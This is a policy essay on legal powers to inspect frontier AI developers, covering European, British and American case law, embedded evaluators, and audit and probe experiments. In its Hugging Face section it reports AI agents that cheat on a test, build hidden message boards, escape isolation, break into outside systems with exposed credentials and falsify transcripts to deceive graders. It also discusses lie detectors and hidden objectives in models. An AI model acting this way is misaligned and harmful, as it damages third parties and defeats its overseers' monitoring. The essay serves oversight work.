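European law on business premises comes mostly from cartel cases. In 1987 European Commission officials arrived at Hoechst, a German chemical company, to look for evidence of price fixing. Hoechst refused to admit them without a court warrant, which a German court later issued. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) the European Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, but it recognised a general protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Commission had to specify the subject and purpose of each inspection, and if a company resisted, it had to rely on the national authorities and respect national safeguards.

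The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings also bind Britain, gave companies more protection in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). French officials investigating road-building contracts had searched 56 companies at the same time and taken several thousand documents without a judge's permission. The court held that a company's offices can count as its "home", and that France had violated the right to respect for the home because officials alone decided the number, length and scale of the searches. An inspection law therefore needs real limits on officials' discretion, and prior approval from a judge is the clearest way to provide them.

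Later that year the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Commission wanted French help in inspecting Roquette Frères, a food-ingredient manufacturer that it suspected of belonging to a cartel. *Roquette Frères* (2002) limited the French judge to deciding whether forcing entry would be arbitrary or excessive, which is the question that Article 75a now leaves to national judges. The judge could not demand the Commission's evidence file, but the Commission had to explain what it suspected, what evidence it was looking for, and why it had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

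An American judge applying *Barlow's* would ask for much less, because a visit that follows a neutral plan requires no suspicion. If the EU's courts apply *Roquette Frères* to AI, the AI Office may have more trouble justifying a routine inspection than one that follows an incident. The courts might not apply it, because product safety authorities make routine visits and the AI Act borrows from product safety law as well as competition law.

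In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the court accepted that the Commission could inspect a company without a prior warrant as long as judges could fully review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions before it. The first inspection was meant to investigate the prices the German railway company charged for electricity, but the Commission had told its officials beforehand about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents on the terminals, which the Commission used to justify further inspections. The court held that officials may act on evidence they find by chance, but may not enter for one reason with instructions to look for something else.

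This seriously constrains the AI Office, which can enter premises to inspect AI systems but not models. If its managers sent officials to inspect a chatbot and told them beforehand to look out for safety tests of the underlying model, the company could have a good case for keeping the results out of any later proceedings. The AI Office would do better to demand the test results openly under Article 91.

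### Servers, staff and documents abroad

A legislature can authorise an inspector to demand a file held in another country, but the inspector needs that country's permission to enter premises there. European officials who want a Californian developer's records therefore have to work through an office, an employee or a computer in Europe.

The most helpful recent case for inspectors concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected its Polish and Dutch offices under an EU law on foreign subsidies, and asked for employees' email accounts stored on servers in China. Nuctech objected that complying would break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice dismissed an appeal in March 2025. These interim decisions carry less weight than a full judgment, but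 they suggest that a frontier developer could not withhold files from an inspection in Dublin merely by keeping them in California. That would fill the gap in Article 75a on files held abroad.

British law is more restrictive when a statute does not mention foreign companies. The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major fraud and bribery, was examining the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. When an executive of the American parent came to London for a meeting, the office handed her a notice demanding documents held in the United States. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court quashed the notice because the parent had no business presence in Britain and Parliament had not clearly extended the power to such companies. A British AI law should therefore expressly cover foreign parent companies, or an inspector might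 get only the records that their British subsidiaries control.

American inspectors would have a much easier task, since most frontier developers are American and US courts generally expect a company to produce documents it controls, wherever it stores them. A federal appeals court made an exception for Microsoft in 2016, holding that a warrant for a customer's emails did not cover those stored on a server in Ireland. Two years later, Congress reversed that result with a law requiring communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

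Inspectors will find it harder to question employees abroad than to obtain files. An engineer in San Francisco can ignore a summons from London unless an American court or the employer gives them reason to comply. Fines also have little effect on a company with no local business. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information notice, but 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. A frontier developer with British offices and customers would have much more reason to comply.

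## Outside investigations of AI developers in 2026

The best evidence on what outsiders can learn from a frontier developer's files comes from a few cases in 2026 in which the developer chose to give them access. Most published accounts were written by the companies or the people they admitted. The cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what a fairly cooperative company will show, but little help in judging what an uncooperative one would hide.

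### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software through a particular known weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks with no solution and looked for ways to cheat. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents left one another messages in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI reports that the agents used login credentials exposed on the public internet, ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day, and disclosed its role on July 21.

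The agents believed a grader would read their transcripts, so they researched how to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 in which the transcript shows an agent running one command when the computer actually ran another. All the fakes they found were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also had administrator access to machines running Artifactory by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. An inspector with a notice to produce would have received the same files and had the same doubts about them.

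### What legal powers would have changed

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues confirm each of these terms in their report, with important qualifications. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

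OpenAI originally agreed to a two-day visit at the end of July. For that visit and the next, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. It did not provide the 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the main message board until the last visit. The investigators estimate that their final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board during the attack.

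A notice to produce would have legally required OpenAI to hand over the missing transcripts, rather than leaving it to choose. The inspector could also have demanded an explanation of how staff had searched. But the first notice might have been no better targeted than OpenAI's first selection. A demand for every transcript from tens of thousands of agents would have been enormous, and a narrower one would have required knowing about the message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the board on August 5. An inspector would probably have needed a second notice, much as the investigators needed further visits.

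The three researchers did not have enough time to read the material themselves, and no legal power would have changed that. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. The researchers could not rule out that the reviewing agents had lied. A public inspectorate would need its own budget for this work, and preferably a model that had no part in the incident.

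The seven questions were about the agents:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could examine, which Fortune reported as July 7 to 13. The researchers' own report gives June 26 as the start date, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

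According to OpenAI's report, agents had built an earlier message board in May, and around May 26 an internal team saw agents using it and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

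Legal powers would have made the most difference here, because an inspector with jurisdiction over safety could have chosen the questions and the dates. The inspector could have demanded the alerts, tickets and messages from May onwards. Compelled testimony would have been more useful for the decision of June 27, since a ticket may not record what the on-call staff knew or whom they told. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications in early July. An inspector could have tested that by interviewing the leaders and the responders separately. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming, but the interviews concerned the agents' behaviour and the data.

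Fully explaining how training had produced the behaviour would require experiments as well as interviews and documents. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including of root causes, could take weeks or months.

An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Inspectors could have checked this explanation by issuing a notice demanding a list of the people able to decrypt the files and a log of who had done so. Entering the premises would have been less useful, because officers would have found only encrypted files. To query the model, an inspector would need the power to order tests, as Ofcom can for online services, or to evaluate the model directly, as the European Commission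 can under Article 92. OpenAI could reasonably object to reactivating a model that had just broken into another company.

A right to enter the building would have changed little, since the investigators were already inside. But they could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of data. An entry power like Ofcom's, which covers electronic information accessible from the premises, would have helped with this, especially in July, before anyone at OpenAI had decided which files were relevant.

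The only exception to OpenAI's right to redact was the investigators' description of the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, whereas their private report had contained more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and stated that they had marked every other redaction important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

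None of the three powers would have removed the restriction on publishing, because a right to obtain a document does not include a right to publish it. But the power to compel access would have reduced a different pressure on the investigators. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting it, though they stand by their conclusions. A public inspector could write a harsh report without worrying about being invited back.

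### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's offices with its consent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies promised the evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak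 to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, but in October it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will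 help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its assessors have much less access than an OpenAI employee. The assessors, whom OpenAI must approve, may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' chains of thought. They may request more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

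In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

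In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be one of a public inspector's main tasks. The inspector could demand the relevant Slack messages by notice and choose which employees to interview. The assessors already work inside OpenAI, so they need these powers far more than a right of entry.

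The companies' control over publication has caused a separate dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

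Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want approval rights over whole reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

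OpenAI's November agreements broadly match what it told Reuters, but they add a serious restriction on publishing. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can request redactions, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so these terms would have barred Transluce from publishing its findings about such a model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful only if the committee acts on them.

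Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce can also explain how restrictions affected its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a favourable finding from a question that nobody could check.

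Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed.

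### How an inspector would know where to look

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models had reached the internet from environments that Anthropic meant to seal off. Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating this incident too.

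Before the summer, an inspector would probably not have known to look. The most useful evidence was in Anthropic's test logs, and an organisation that noticed an intruder would have struggled to trace the intrusion to an AI company's experiment. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16 but learned of OpenAI's involvement only on July 20. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI itself realised it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

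Once OpenAI had disclosed the attack, an inspector with jurisdiction over the whole industry could have asked every frontier developer whether agents in its tests had reached outside systems. Under *Morton Salt*, an American agency would not have needed to suspect any of them. A statutory notice might have exposed Anthropic's breaches only a few days before Anthropic disclosed them, but the inspector could also have used it to obtain the logs and the date on which staff first knew of the breaches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack, so one company's incident is a good reason to question the others.

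A duty to report incidents would be a more dependable trigger, provided it covered the right events. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger California's reporting duty, which focuses narrowly on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Anthropic's breaches also happened during evaluations, so they probably did not trigger the duty either. A better rule would require companies to report whenever their agents gain unauthorised access to someone else's computers or accounts, even in a test.

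Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to report in May. OpenAI's report describes an agent using someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 13 to look for a file. On May 26, other agents used six more sets of credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the breach that Hugging Face disclosed in July. But an inspector who read about that activity could have asked how the agents were getting onto the internet.

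However, a company can report only what its staff notice, and executives may not hear about it. The duty to report should therefore begin when a responder or monitoring team learns of an incident, rather than when senior management does. It could also cover outside testers. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of their tests. Reuters saw a contract that could bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so a law would have to let testers report to the inspector even without that consent.

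A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, posted on LessWrong, suggested compulsory investigations for incidents above a set level of severity, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of American air crashes. A severity threshold is sensible for full investigations, but it would exclude the network alert of June 27, which seemed minor at the time. Inspectors should therefore also receive short reports of lesser incidents. There may be many of these. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

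Whistleblowers could reveal incidents that a company fails to report or plays down. At OpenAI, employees had seen the agents' messages and unauthorised internet use weeks before the attack. With a confidential tip from one of these employees, an inspector would have known what to ask for in a notice to produce. In the United States, the tip could also have supported an administrative warrant.

Employees have reason to be cautious. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He argues that the dismissals may discourage others whether or not they were justified. Apollo is also a poor channel for confidential complaints, because it must involve OpenAI before talking to an unapproved employee. An inspectorate would need a secure way to receive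 tips and a law against retaliation.

Routine inspections do not depend on a company reporting a problem or an employee coming forward. But an inspector who visited every three months, on dates unrelated to events, would have had only about an even chance of arriving between May 26, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board, and July 11, when the agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems. The inspector would then have had to recognise the danger in records that OpenAI's responders had read without stopping the test.

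## Experiments on inspection and on access to models

Nobody has run an experiment on compulsory inspection of an AI developer. The best evidence on whether inspections change what companies do comes from studies of workplace safety in California and pollution control in Gujarat, India. Researchers have also run experiments on AI models to measure how much an examiner gains from access to a model's internals.

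### Workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries of about 2% to 18%.

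Inspected firms did not seem to lose sales, jobs or creditworthiness, and they were no more likely to close. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. He suggested that employers had fixed the violations inspectors found, learned from the inspectors, or paid more attention to safety after a visit.

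The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because employers' injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to keep better ones, so a useful inspection can increase the number of recorded injuries. Similarly, if an AI developer reported twice as many incidents after an inspection, the cause might be more honest reporting rather than greater danger, so legislators should not judge an AI inspectorate by the number of incidents reported.

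In the California study, Cal/OSHA chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to assemble the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and number of employees. The study was therefore not quite a randomised trial. A Department of Labor review pointed out that the comparison group might include firms the agency had selected but never inspected, and rated the causal evidence "moderate". However, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

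This study would be hard to repeat with AI developers. The firms studied had 34 employees on average, and injuries were common enough to count. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so a study of AI inspections would have to count something more common, such as agents gaining unauthorised access to other people's computers. Improvements might also fade faster in AI. A guard fitted to a machine can protect workers for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software.

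### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules seemed fairly strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

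Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
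- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The researchers think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator had a record of doing so, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once.

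Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the terms of the auditors' employment, rather than a shortage of honest auditors, caused the false reports. The finding matters for the dispute over private AI auditors because the FRONTIER Act relies partly on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence, and a similar threat in Gujarat's rules did not prevent false reports.

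The researchers introduced the four changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could secretly pay even a randomly assigned auditor for a good report. An AI law that only changed who appoints the auditor might therefore achieve much less than the trial did. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator acted on the researchers' recommendations about how to allocate auditors to plants. 3ie, which promotes evaluations of development programmes, helped to fund the trial.

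For AI, the closest equivalent to a repeat measurement is for a second examiner to re-run a sample of the auditor's tests. This would catch invented results but do little about a badly designed test. The engineering colleges could measure the same chemicals at the same outlets with standard equipment, but there is no standard measurement of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

### Why more inspections did less than expected

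*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the regulator's own inspections, which the researchers ran while testing the new audit system. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly better.

The researchers blame poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to be dirtiest. It may inspect those plants ten times a year, while half of all plants get less than one inspection a year. The extra random inspections found fewer extreme violators, which are the plants the regulator penalizes most harshly. Many of the extra visits therefore probably went to plants that had few violations to fix or little reason to fear a penalty.

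Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator chooses plants to separate the effects of targeting and extra visits. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model as well as the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance barely rose. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and could reduce emissions further with better monitoring.

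Random inspections worked in California, which seems to contradict the Gujarat result. One likely reason for the difference is that Cal/OSHA's visits reached firms that often had no other recent inspection, while the extra visits in Gujarat were added to a programme that already targeted the worst plants. Incentives may also have differed, since an employer saves money when fewer workers get hurt, but a factory that treats its wastewater mostly benefits other people. Frontier AI looks more like pollution, because most of the damage from a rogue agent or an AI-assisted weapon would fall on outsiders. A developer might therefore need the threat of a penalty as well as an inspector's advice.

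The Gujarat result is also in tension with American law, because under *Marshall v. Barlow's* an agency without specific evidence of a violation needs a neutral plan to get an administrative warrant. A fixed schedule of visits to every frontier developer would satisfy that rule, and inspectors could still use their judgement about which of the listed records to read and which systems to examine. Incident reports and tips from employees would give them some of the information that the Gujarat regulator lacked.

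### How much access to a model an examiner needs

Developers resist giving outsiders access to a model's internal workings, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an examiner could compensate for limited access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many of the model's responses it received, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power.

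At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of calculation between input and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. The researchers tested each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times.

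In one task, the probe had to measure discrimination by estimating a model's fairness gap, the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommended 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap would be 0.15. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this task and gave the probe between 4 and 100 responses per estimate. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes of moderate size or larger, extra responses cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which the probe could already see.

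Internal access mattered much more when the probe had to detect a cheating developer. In this task, the developer received a question but sometimes reported the model's response to a different one. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan applicant, and the developer might show the auditor the model's response to a similar applicant whom it accepts. The researchers built another 1,500 small models and chose substitute responses that would look plausible.

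Each probe's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many responses they had. Access to the model's score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the answer added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More data stopped helping much after about 100 questions per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

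The layer nearest the input was probably useful because it still carried traces of the question that later layers had lost. The researchers also argue that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of calculation than to change an answer. But their hypothetical developer supplied real calculations for the wrong question and did not try to fake any. Catching a developer that invented calculations would take a more capable examiner, who checked whether many responses were consistent with one another.

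The remaining task was to detect lies by four publicly available language models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Users had asked the models whether various statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

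Access to the hidden layer nearest the reply raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could not fully replace this access, except for Mistral's model. On average, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, whose lies were easier to spot from the text.

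These high scores apply only to the kind of lie on which the researchers had trained the probes. When they tried the same probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results slightly worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie. A likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which a model that deceived people for other reasons would not show.

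Goyal and colleagues describe the three tasks as illustrative and warn that other audits may produce different results. The models in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny. The four language models were much larger but still well short of today's frontier, and the researchers tested them on a benchmark rather than in realistic use. The researchers also knew which replies were lies when they trained the probes, whereas an inspector examining a new model might have no reliable examples to learn from. But a better method might achieve better results with the same access, so the scores aren't an upper limit on what an inspector could achieve.

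### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had four teams search for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions through its interface, did not find it.

The auditing game resembles a real inspection more closely than the probe experiments do, because people had to decide what to look for. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. That matters for an inspection law, because a developer may be able to show inspectors some training data without exposing the weights. Only one team had to rely on questions alone, so its failure may also have been partly due to a lack of skill or bad luck.

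Other evidence suggests that the advantage of internal access can be small. In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared deception detectors and found that those with internal access did only slightly better than those without. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They seem to be right about concealment, but for something like a fairness gap, an examiner who sees only a model's answers may do nearly as well as one with full access, given enough data and computing power.

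### Documents, queries and internals

An inspection law needs to distinguish questions about a company from questions about its model. Documents are the best evidence of what a company knew, decided and did. They can show whether the board saw a worrying test result, when staff first noticed an alert, who could open the model weights, and whether the company ran the tests it had promised. An inspector could not learn any of this from the model, however many queries the law allowed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

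No experiment has measured how much inspectors learn from a developer's files. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents or logs, although they suggest that others could. The case for powers to obtain documents rests on the kind of question an inspector has to answer, and on incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

An inspector needs to query a model to find out how it behaves in situations that the company did not test or record. For example, the inspector might check whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, whether a new way of phrasing a request defeats its safeguards, or whether it treats two groups differently. Rare behaviour takes many queries to detect. If an agent tries to escape its test environment in one of every 1,000 tests on average, an inspector who runs 100 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 tests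 for a 95% chance. The power to query a model could be almost useless if the law let the developer decide the number of queries.

Queries are less reliable when the model may recognise a test and behave differently. The inspector then has to work out why the model answered as it did and whether it would answer the same way outside the test. Examining the model's internals may help with this, and may also help to reveal a hidden objective or to check that a response the developer supplied came from the question asked. But detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar lies, so an inspector should not certify a model as honest just because a detector found nothing. A suspicious result would be a good reason to run more tests, demand the training records and interview staff.

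Inspectors need several kinds of evidence to answer some questions. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. An inspector could read the original test logs to see whether the developer left out bad results, then repeat a sample of the tests to check that the logs are accurate. If the model refused far more often in tests than in ordinary use, the inspector would have good reason to examine the model's internals.

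A notice to produce covers documents, and a power like Ofcom's to order tests would cover most queries. Access to internals probably needs its own provision, like the European Commission's under Article 92 of the AI Act. Specifying a fixed level of access in law would be a mistake, because the layer nearest the input helped to catch a cheating developer but was of little use for detecting most lies. The Commission's rules sensibly tie access to the aims of each evaluation.

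An inspector could also get access to a model's internals without a copy of its weights. The probes in the lie-detection task used only the text of the conversation and numbers that the model produced while processing it. A developer could run the model on its own machines and give an inspector those numbers, though the inspector would still need a way to confirm they came from the right model.

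## How trade secrets, legal privilege and publication rules limit an inspector

A developer that calls a document confidential could mean that the inspector may not see it, that the inspector may not share it with another agency or an outside expert, or that the public may not read it. Trade-secret law mostly limits sharing and publication. Legal privilege is the main ground for keeping a document from the inspector.

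### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Many safety records would qualify, such as test results that reveal which training method worked best. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that AI companies rely heavily on trade secret protection. Model weights are produced by a mathematical process with no human author, so copyright does not cover them, and patents suit only some AI inventions. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection, but a company can show it to an official who must keep it confidential without losing that protection.

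Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect business secrets, including source code. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the article gives companies no right to refuse a request because the answer contains a secret. But authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and they must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. An inspector who deleted last year's logs could not compare them with this year's, so the authority should state at the outset that it needs the logs for later comparison.

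Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is much more pessimistic about Article 78, arguing that companies can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality, while regulators must meet a high and undefined standard. The Act indeed does not define "strictly necessary", and a developer could use the phrase to delay an inquiry. But a company that withholds a file still risks a fine, and the Commission does not have to prove that the file contains no secrets.

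Under Article 78, the Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission might be unable to send a developer's logs to an American agency, even if the logs showed that a rival's agents had attacked an American company. The article still allows authorities to issue warnings.

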